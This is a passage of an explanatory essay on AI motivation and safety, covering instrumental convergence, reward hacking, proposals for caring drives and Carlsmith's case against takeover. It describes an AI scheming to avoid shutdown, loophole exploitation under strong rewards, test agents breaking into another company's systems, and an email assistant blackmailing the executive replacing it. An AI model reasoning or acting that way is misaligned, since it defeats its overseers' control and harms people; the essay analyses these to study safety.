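Language models complicate the claim that an AI has no shortcut for understanding others. Claude uses the same patterns to represent the assistant's emotions and other people's. Learning from human text has therefore evidently produced something like the shared machinery that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, although sharing these patterns doesn't mean that Claude minds another person's pain.

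### Self-preservation without a fear of death

A machine with no fear of death may still have a good reason to avoid being switched off. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom builds on this in his *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things help with so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources.

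Suppose the cube-making AI has enough titanium to make 1,000 cubes a day for 100 days, but its owners plan to switch it off after ten. It would then make 90,000 fewer cubes. If it could spend one day on a scheme with an even chance of stopping them, it would expect to save 45,000 cubes and lose the 1,000 it could have made that day. It should therefore try the scheme, even though it has no aversion to being switched off in itself.

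Omohundro's "drives" are instrumental goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that we might resist by willpower. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do so. An instrumental goal can lead to the same behaviour as a fear of death, but not when circumstances change.

| Situation | AI that wants only cubes | Person who fears death |
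|---|---|---|
| An identical copy will carry on the work | Lets its owners switch it off | Still afraid |
| A faster machine with the same goal will replace it | Helps with the handover | Still afraid |
| The replacement will make paperclips instead | Resists | Still afraid |
| There are no more cubes to make or protect | Has no reason to go on | Still afraid |

An instrumental goal also requires some understanding. A newborn cries when a nurse pricks her heel, though she has no idea what an injury is. The AI, by contrast, has to work out that being switched off means fewer cubes. Until it can, its owners can switch it off without resistance. It must also care about the future. A machine whose only goal is to finish a translation by this evening has little reason to protect itself tomorrow.

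But a mind can come to value an instrumental goal for its own sake. The girl who first played fair to please her aunt may later value fairness itself. If training repeatedly rewarded a machine for keeping itself running, the machine might likewise come to value staying on, and would then resist being shut down even when a copy could take over.

### Is human nature mostly curiosity and power?

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about brains and AI, thinks these widely useful goals are close to the core of human nature. In comments exchanged with Byrnes, he argued that people are mostly general learners driven by curiosity, empowerment and altruism. He thinks hunger, thirst and pain matter less because they usually stop affecting us once we relieve them.

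Empowerment here, as for Belikov, means having many options with predictable effects. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* introduced it as a single measure that would suit any kind of body, so designers wouldn't need to invent a new goal for each one.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes agrees that a clear-thinking person who wanted to empower herself would do much of what people already do, such as looking after her health, winning friends and status, learning skills, saving money and keeping up with gossip. But he sees two problems with treating empowerment as the drive behind this behavior. It doesn't explain why people have sex and raise children, and a baby can't work out which actions will give her more options later in life.

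Cannell argues that status-seeking is learned rather than innate. In this account, a child's brain rewards her for gaining control over whatever affects her. She first learns to control her arms. Then she discovers that much of what happens to her depends on what her parents think, so she learns to influence that as well, and status-seeking develops from this.

Byrnes thinks status-seeking is partly innate, and uses anger to show that a drive's usefulness isn't enough to explain it. A reputation for revenge can protect people, because others learn not to cross them. But people with quick tempers don't get angry for that reason, and many never realise that their anger helps them. Some take revenge even when it ruins everything else they want. Cannell answers that anger is innate, and that revenge results when an angry person makes plans.

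That answer is reasonable, but it adds another innate part to a theory that was appealing because it needed so few. Cannell already makes exceptions for sex, fear and altruism. He also accepted Byrnes's guess that a full description of human innate rewards might take thousands of lines of code. The theory gives a good explanation of why children want to control things, but a weaker one of why Byrnes would value being secretly admired by Tom Hanks.

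Their argument about landscapes shows how hard it is to settle such questions. People in many countries like pictures with water and trees. Byrnes suspects that a crude detector in the brainstem makes certain scenes pleasant because our ancestors did well in similar places. Cannell thinks people like scenes that offer information and somewhere to explore. Byrnes asked why anyone would then enjoy looking at an empty river after seeing it for three years, and Cannell answered that the light and weather keep changing. Neither theory sharply predicts which pictures people will hang.

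Cannell and Byrnes agree more about machines. Both think a machine could be powerful without altruism, and that one driven only by curiosity or empowerment would be dangerous. But Cannell expects AI systems to absorb most of their values from human culture, while Byrnes expects developers to add rewards that no human has ever had. So far, developers of language models have relied on human culture and also added rewards of that kind.

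### Heylighen's opposing case

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He argues that values began with life. An organism dies unless it constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process called *autopoiesis*. In his view, the difference between good and bad comes from whether something helps or threatens that process. A thirsty animal, for example, will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river does nothing to avoid drying up.

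Animals evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. Bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Humans have many of these mechanisms, from pain to social norms. Heylighen stresses that they often conflict and don't add up to a single score. He thinks this makes us more adaptable, because a strong desire for one thing rarely goes unchecked.

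Language models have no such process to maintain. If a data centre lost power, the model would stop and do nothing to get the power back. Heylighen says a model has "acquired preferences" from text and training, but no inherent values. Its goals come from its users. Because developers select models for being useful, he expects them to be submissive rather than domineering, and he worries more about chatbots that encourage people's delusions.

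Heylighen objects to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a planner has too many possibilities to consider. If a chess game has about 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, and the real world has far more possibilities. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. He concludes that an intelligent system needs values from the start to pick out what is relevant.

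Language models avoid the problem by choosing a plausible next word, and they learned what is plausible from people. If you ask one to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly not add "a type of motor sport". In the same way, Heylighen argues, a model asked to design a paperclip factory will never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. A system that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance. To remove every obstacle to its goal, it would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have to deal with rust.

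Heylighen makes an exception for AI systems that could copy themselves with variations. Natural selection would then favour those that spread best, and they might come to compete with people for electricity.

### What the search problem proves

Heylighen is right that nobody can plan by checking every possibility. But Stockfish wins at chess without checking 10⁸⁸ games and without human values. It needs only a good estimate of which positions are promising. The cube-making AI could likewise estimate which situations tend to lead to more cubes. Such estimates are a value function, and having one is different from caring about people. The frame problem shows that a capable mind needs some way to judge what is relevant, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

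Resources are attractive as instrumental goals because they are useful even to an AI that can't foresee what will go wrong. Similarly, a person who wants to be rich saves money, which helps with most misfortunes, instead of preparing for every possible one.

Human text contains plenty of advice about gaining power. People with a big project commonly look for more money and try to keep their jobs, so a model that has learned what people usually do should assign these steps a reasonable probability. Learning from people may make a plan to grind up humans very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out ordinary self-protection or ambition.

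### Agents that train on long tasks

Heylighen bases his account on text prediction and on training that uses human feedback. Developers now also reward models for completing long tasks, often using an automatic test of success. A model that passes such a test gets the reward even if a person would not have approved of every step.

Strong rewards can make very unlikely behaviour common. The example of the bad poem multiplied each old probability by 2^(r/β), and a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty for change, gives the reward more effect. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt half the time, but the attempt fails and earns 0. A loophole that it would use about once in a million times (1/2²⁰) earns 1. With β at 0.05, the result is:

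| Behaviour | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × 2^(r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Loophole | 1/2²⁰ | 1 | 1 |

The loophole ends up twice as likely as the honest attempt. In practice, training can reward the loophole only after the model stumbles on it, which might never happen if the chance is one in a million. But a long task lets a model reach a strange result through a series of ordinary steps. For example, programmers often look at how a test works, and a model that has done so may then notice a way to cheat.

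In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into another company's systems. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. If METR is right, the agents broke in as a means to an end and didn't need a drive for power to do it. This fits Heylighen's claim that a model's goals come from outside it, but fits much less well with his claim that what a model has learned from people will keep the steps it takes towards those goals decent.

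Heylighen partly anticipates the problem. He warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes, and he thinks developers would be foolish to do so. But rewards for passing a test already push models some way in that direction. He hopes that better safeguards will prevent obvious wrongs such as blackmail. They might, but safeguards are a different protection from the one he derives from his theory.

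### Passive, indifferent or power-seeking

These theories lead to three predictions about a capable machine. Heylighen expects it to be passive unless someone gives it a task. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to have its own goals and be indifferent to people, so it would seek power only as a means to those goals. If Cannell is right about empowerment, a machine could also want power from the start.

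| Situation | Passive | Indifferent | Power-seeking from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given it a task | Does nothing | Pursues its own goals | Tries to gain more control |
| Its owners plan to switch it off | Accepts this | Resists if its goals would suffer | Resists |
| People are in its way | Looks for an acceptable way round them | Removes them if that is the cheapest method | Depends on whether it also has altruism |

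An ordinary chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it, as Heylighen would predict. Models look less passive once they have a task. For example, the email assistant in Anthropic's test sometimes blackmailed the executive who was about to replace it. The blackmail could come from instrumental planning, a drive to survive, or imitation of how threatened characters behave in stories.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to promise the assistant that its replacement will do the same work in the same way. An assistant that cared only about the work should then stop the blackmail. If it continued, the cause would more likely be a drive or imitation, and researchers could try to separate those two by repeating the threat of replacement in a setting that looks nothing like a thriller.

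## Proposals to give AI systems caring drives

Several researchers want developers to build AI systems that care what happens to people. A system that sits idle until somebody gives it a task doesn't care, and neither does one whose only goal is titanium cubes. The researchers disagree about where in the system the caring should go, and nobody has yet shown that they can build one that cares.

### Hinton's AI mothers

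Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal in a speech in August 2025. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he thinks trying to keep very intelligent machines permanently subservient won't work. So he looked for a case in which a less intelligent being guides a more intelligent one, and his example was a baby whose crying gets its mother out of bed.

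Hinton said in September 2026 that today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not about our wellbeing (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But it could realise this without caring, just as the sociopaths Byrnes knew could say which actions were honourable without caring.

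Hinton's proposal can't be tested yet because he hasn't said what engineers should build or which part of the system would hold the instinct. According to Entrepreneur, he admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to do it technically. Researchers still had no reliable method when he repeated the proposal in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught*.

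A machine that can edit its own code might delete its maternal instinct, but in a speech in Tenerife he gave a reason to think the instinct would last. A mother who longs to sleep while her baby cries still wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). The argument about titanium cubes also relies on the idea that a mind judges any change to its goals by what it wants now, but the outcome here is better.

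A maternal instinct works as a model for AI only if the mother wants the baby to be well. If she merely hated the noise of its crying, she could wear earplugs, and she would be glad to lose the instinct. Engineers would have to build the first motive and not the second, but the two lead to much the same behaviour until there is a way to escape the noise without helping the baby. Hinton also warns that a system may recognise a test and behave well during it, so offering the system a similar escape in a test might not show which motive it has.

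An AI that really cared about people could still leave them with little say, much as a baby can summon its mother but she decides when it goes to bed. Hinton said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligent AI would often take control simply because that gets things done.

### LeCun's fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Hinton's 2025 speech by saying that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had recommended for years. LeCun would build a machine that can act only to complete the tasks people give it, within hardwired limits. The two main limits would be submission to humans and empathy, and there would be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these limits to animal instincts.

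His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes where such objectives would go. One part of the machine predicts what each possible plan would lead to. Another part, the *intrinsic cost*, scores how bad the predicted situation is, and training can never alter it. A third part, the *critic*, learns to estimate what costs will follow later. The machine picks the plan with the lowest total:

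total cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate of later cost

This resembles Byrnes's division of the brain, with the intrinsic cost as the steering subsystem and the critic as a learned value function.

Researchers have tested parts of the design, but not the caring part. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta used a system called V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms. They showed the robot a picture of the result they wanted, and it chose movements it predicted would bring the scene closer to the picture. A computer can measure the distance between two pictures, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a plan would hurt somebody. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves this problem unsolved. If the intrinsic cost counted unhappy faces, for example, the machine could reduce it by avoiding people. Training couldn't correct that mistake, because it can't alter the intrinsic cost.

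Submission and empathy can also conflict. If a landlord told the machine to frighten a tenant into leaving, it would have to disobey the landlord or harm the tenant. LeCun lists both drives without saying which should take priority. Hinton would presumably choose empathy, since he expects submission to fail.

### Gopnik's gardeners

In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik contrasts parents who try to shape a child to a plan, as a carpenter shapes wood, with parents who, like gardeners, provide good conditions and let the child grow in her own way. She prefers the second approach. On this view, good care helps someone pursue goals that the carer didn't choose and may not share.

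An AI on this model would try to increase what people can do for themselves. This is close to empowerment, except that the AI would increase the person's options rather than its own. Yuqing Du and colleagues tried this in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Their program made people more successful at landing a simulated spacecraft, even though it did not know where they wanted to land. It could help because a spacecraft that responds well to its controls is useful for any destination.

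The same reward could have bad results outside a game. A machine rewarded for increasing a person's options might give a gambler a credit card, and it may take options from someone else in order to help that person. It might also discourage marriage, because people who marry deliberately give up some options.

Gopnik has also written that we love children because we care for them, more than the other way around. If machines worked like this, developers might not need to build in love at the start, since looking after people would produce it. But adults who grow fond of a baby already have human brains, and a machine can do useful work for people, as a dishwasher does, without coming to love them.

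*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) explains the limits of AI partly through a story about a digital child. People would be the parents of such a child, which reverses Hinton's picture of AI as the parent. This arrangement is open to Byrnes's warning that a loving family's lessons depend on drives the machine may lack.

### Starting simple and learning the rest

Developers could perhaps give AI systems caring drives and let them learn their other values from experience. Bostrom considered this idea in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name *associative value accretion*. He wrote that people start with a few fairly simple preferences, such as a dislike of painful stimuli, and with dispositions to acquire new preferences from certain experiences. For example, a woman who loves her husband wants him to be well for his own sake, although her genes contain no description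 of a husband or of wellbeing. Her genes build a brain that learns such concepts over many years and then comes to care about some of the things it has learned to recognise.

If a machine could learn values from experience as humans do, programmers would have to write only its starting dispositions. But Bostrom thought the human dispositions might be complicated and hard to reproduce in a machine that works differently. A machine with a slightly wrong copy could draw different lessons from the same experiences and end up with goals nobody intended. He left open how difficult it would be to make the copy precise enough.

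A machine that could edit its own code might also stop itself from acquiring new values and keep the ones it had at the equivalent of age four. A child can't do this as she grows up.

Pretraining has since made one part of the task easier, because language models learn what people mean by "husband" and "wellbeing". This doesn't mean they learn to care about either the way the woman does.

### Motives that fit too closely or too loosely

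Byrnes's research programme is a detailed attempt at the starting point Bostrom had in mind. He wants to work out which innate circuits make people feel compassion and want to be liked, and then write something similar into the reward function of a brain-like machine. The reward function would be part of the machine's steering subsystem, and the learning subsystem would build particular values from it. Nobody can test the whole plan, because nobody has found the circuits in people or built such a machine.

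In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains why even a promising reward function might produce bad motives. The machine he describes has one procedure for updating beliefs and another for updating desires. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your beliefs, while trying a new hobby and loving it also changes your desires. The second procedure keeps pulling the machine's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes.

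Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each smile its camera detects. People smile when it helps them, so it learns to help, and the value it assigns to helping rises towards 1. One day it happens to point the camera at a poster of ten smiling people and gets 10 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value it assigns to looking at the poster jumps from 0 to 5, and from then on it chooses the poster over helping people. A more capable machine could do worse, such as kidnapping people's families to force them to give it good feedback, an example Byrnes gives.

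Developers could switch off the second procedure before the machine finds the poster. The machine would go on helping people, but it would stop learning before it met a grieving man who doesn't smile at anyone, so its value for sitting with him would stay at 0. Byrnes calls this fault under-sculpting, and he calls the fault with the poster over-sculpting.

There may be no good moment to stop the machine's learning. Developers might want it to learn not to mislead people, but people get annoyed only when they notice that it has misled them, so Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught" first.

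Another method is to find the machine's own concept of human flourishing, mark it as very desirable, and prevent later learning from changing that. Byrnes worries about how the machine would behave when the world changes. A person who wonders whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing imagines it and notices how she feels, so her concept draws on her innate reactions every time she uses it. The machine has only a set of associations, which may conflict in a new situation, and its behavior could then depend on accidents of its training.

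A commenter on the essay replied that Claude already reasons well about odd cases, using moral intuitions that come from somewhere in its training. Byrnes had partly answered this in a footnote, where he noted that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a case that sounds odd to us may not be new to a model. But he thinks truly new cases will come, as the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

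People avoid the worst of both faults, and Byrnes uses a story to explain how. He imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy his wife a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, without anyone ever knowing. He would refuse, because his innate reward depends partly on what he is thinking, and the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI whose reward depends only on visible results would lose no reward for a harm that nobody detects, and might learn that it can gain reward by breaking rules in secret.

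Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that recognises other people's feelings keeps working when we are alone, but learns only when someone is actually there. This would explain why a man who often hurt absent people and got away with it wouldn't learn that they don't matter, and so would keep the compassion he learned around others.

This idea is ingenious but, like the rest of Byrnes's theory of social instincts, unproven. He also thinks that rewards of this type are necessary but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, also depends on thoughts, but he expects it to make a machine more dangerous. He ends the essay without offering a plan.

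### Two experiments on built-in drives

In two experiments in 2026, researchers gave machines built-in drives, though not caring ones. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes splitting an AI agent into two parts. A small "id" would determine whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and a language model, the "ego", would work out how to do it. Shkolnikov tested only the claim that a drive can develop in a system too simple to reason.

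In Shkolnikov's simulation, a body moved around a dish that contained food. A controller consisting of 20 numbers helped steer the body until the controller's time ran out, and that time ran down 20 times more slowly near the food. An altered copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then took over the same body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stayed near it lasted longer and left more copies. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages at once and repeated each condition three times.

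At first, a separate guidance signal pushed the body roughly towards the food. He expected the controllers to learn to use their sensors, but they developed a constant backward push that stopped the body from turning and left it resting just inside the feeding zone. When he made the guidance signal out of date, this no longer worked, and the controllers learned to use the sensors. He then swapped left and right in the food sensor.

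| Condition | Share of time near food |
|---|---|
| Best constant push, with outdated guidance | 41% |
| Steering rule written by hand | 67% |
| Evolved controllers, three runs | 68%, 74% and 86% |
| After the swap, controllers that could no longer change | Under 1% |
| After the swap, controllers still evolving | Above 41% in all three runs |

The controllers had no stated goal, but Shkolnikov concedes that lasting longer acts as a measure of fitness for the population. The result is something like hunger, a tendency to stay where a controller lasts longest, and it has nothing to do with anyone else's welfare. If a machine kept adapting this way, it could lose a caring habit once the habit stopped helping it last. Shkolnikov recognizes this danger and proposes keeping firm limits outside the part that adapts. He hasn't tested those limits, or the id together with a language model. The paper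 is a preprint by one independent researcher, and three runs is a very small sample.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, started from values instead. Their agent lives in a simulated house and has no tasks. It has seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten, each with a weight that says how much it matters to this particular agent. A language model suggests goals, criticises and revises them, and passes them to a conventional planning program that turns them into actions. The agent tries to maximise:

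score = weight 1 × gain in value 1 + weight 2 × gain in value 2 + …

Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 4 to stewardship and playing a game adds 5 to hedonism. For an agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism, cleaning scores 3.2 and the game scores 1, so the agent cleans. If the weights are reversed, cleaning scores 0.8 and the game scores 4, so the agent plays.

Zhang and colleagues tested five personalities, each starting either rested or exhausted. The agent scored 17.1 on average, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other designs, and it did a wider variety of things. A version that couldn't revise its plan scored slightly higher, at 18.3. An exhausted "achiever" slept before pursuing its ambitions. However, a language model awarded the scores. Its judgements correlated strongly with those of 13 people, but the results varied a lot between scenarios. When the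 evaluator tried to infer each agent's priorities from its behaviour, the new design did no better than the others, which had received the same descriptions of the values.

These values are closer to instructions than to innate drives, since the language model reads them and works out what an agent with such priorities would do. The experiment also leaves out caring for other people. Nobody else lives in the house, so the researchers dropped universalism and merged benevolence with conformity to make stewardship, which here means looking after the home. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agent would respond to someone who needed help, such as a child who fell down the stairs while it was tidying.

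### The other human drives

A faithful copy of human social drives would include the unpleasant ones. A machine with the circuit that Byrnes proposes would enjoy the misfortunes of anyone it classified as an enemy.

Maternal care is also partial to one's own young. A mother rat will attack a stranger that comes near her pups. Human parents buy toys for their own children with money that could pay for other children's medicine. An AI with a maternal drive might protect the people it treats as family against everyone else, and those people might be the customers of one company or the citizens of one country.

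Sympathy can lead people to act unfairly even toward those they have nothing against. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Daniel Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of the students asked to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

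The commenter who defended Claude also raised slavery. Owners lived beside enslaved people and saw them suffer every day, so being near people is evidently not enough to make someone care about them. He exaggerated when he wrote that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, since the enslaved presumably did. But he is probably right that argument and culture have done much to widen people's sympathies. If so, a machine with only the innate part of human morality might have sympathies as narrow as a slave owner's.

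Bostrom thought human nature too prone to evil for a machine that might become all-powerful, and suggested aiming for something kinder than the human norm. Designers could try to keep compassion and leave out spite, but human drives restrain one another. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval keeps sympathy in check, so designers who left out that desire, to prevent vanity and rivalry, might also remove the AI's reason for asking permission before helping.

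### Safe without being human

If human drives are hard to copy and have mixed effects, developers might do better to aim for something else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, argues that an AI's motives could be quite alien and still be safe enough for some purposes. He is replying to Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect current training methods to produce a complicated mix of strange drives, and a powerful machine with such drives to take over and leave no room for humans.

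Carlsmith largely accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in a machine that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, since they could lead to a worthless future. But he points out that a machine with perfect goals would also have reason to take over, and Hinton fears that a benevolent machine would do so. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and he thinks this leaves more room for error.

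The motives that matter most for this are about actions rather than outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't tell a lie today even to avoid telling five next week. Similarly, an AI could refuse to resist being switched off, whatever it expected to achieve by staying on. Its reason needn't resemble a human one, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition programs, which make mistakes no person would make but are often reliable enough to use.

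He also thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky move too quickly from a machine having some reason to take over to its trying to. It might expect to fail, or be strongly averse to the methods. With some invented numbers, suppose success would be worth 10 to a machine, failure would cost it 20, and obeying is worth 0:

| Chance of success | Aversion to the method | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | −16 |
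| 99.9% | 5 | about +5 |
| 99.9% | 15 | about −5 |
| 99.9% | 0, because it found a method it doesn't mind | about +10 |

In the first row, security measures provide most of the protection and a mild aversion is enough. In the second, the machine is so powerful that only a strong aversion would stop it. The last row shows the objection to such rules that Carlsmith takes most seriously. A machine that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying, and the more capable it is, the more ways it will have. Strange motives add to the danger because people can't easily predict where they will fail to restrain the machine.

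So his argument is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to restrain machines smarter than we are, and his disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky about this is mostly over how likely it is to fail.

Carlsmith's optimism about the intermediate stage rests partly on how well current models behave. They learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, and their good behaviour often carries over to new situations. He complains that pessimists count every misbehaving chatbot as evidence and ignore the well-behaved ones. The complaint is fair, but the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 are serious evidence for the pessimists. If METR is right about their motives, the agents had no alien goals but lacked a strong enough aversion to breaking in, and Carlsmith's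 proposal can't work without that aversion.
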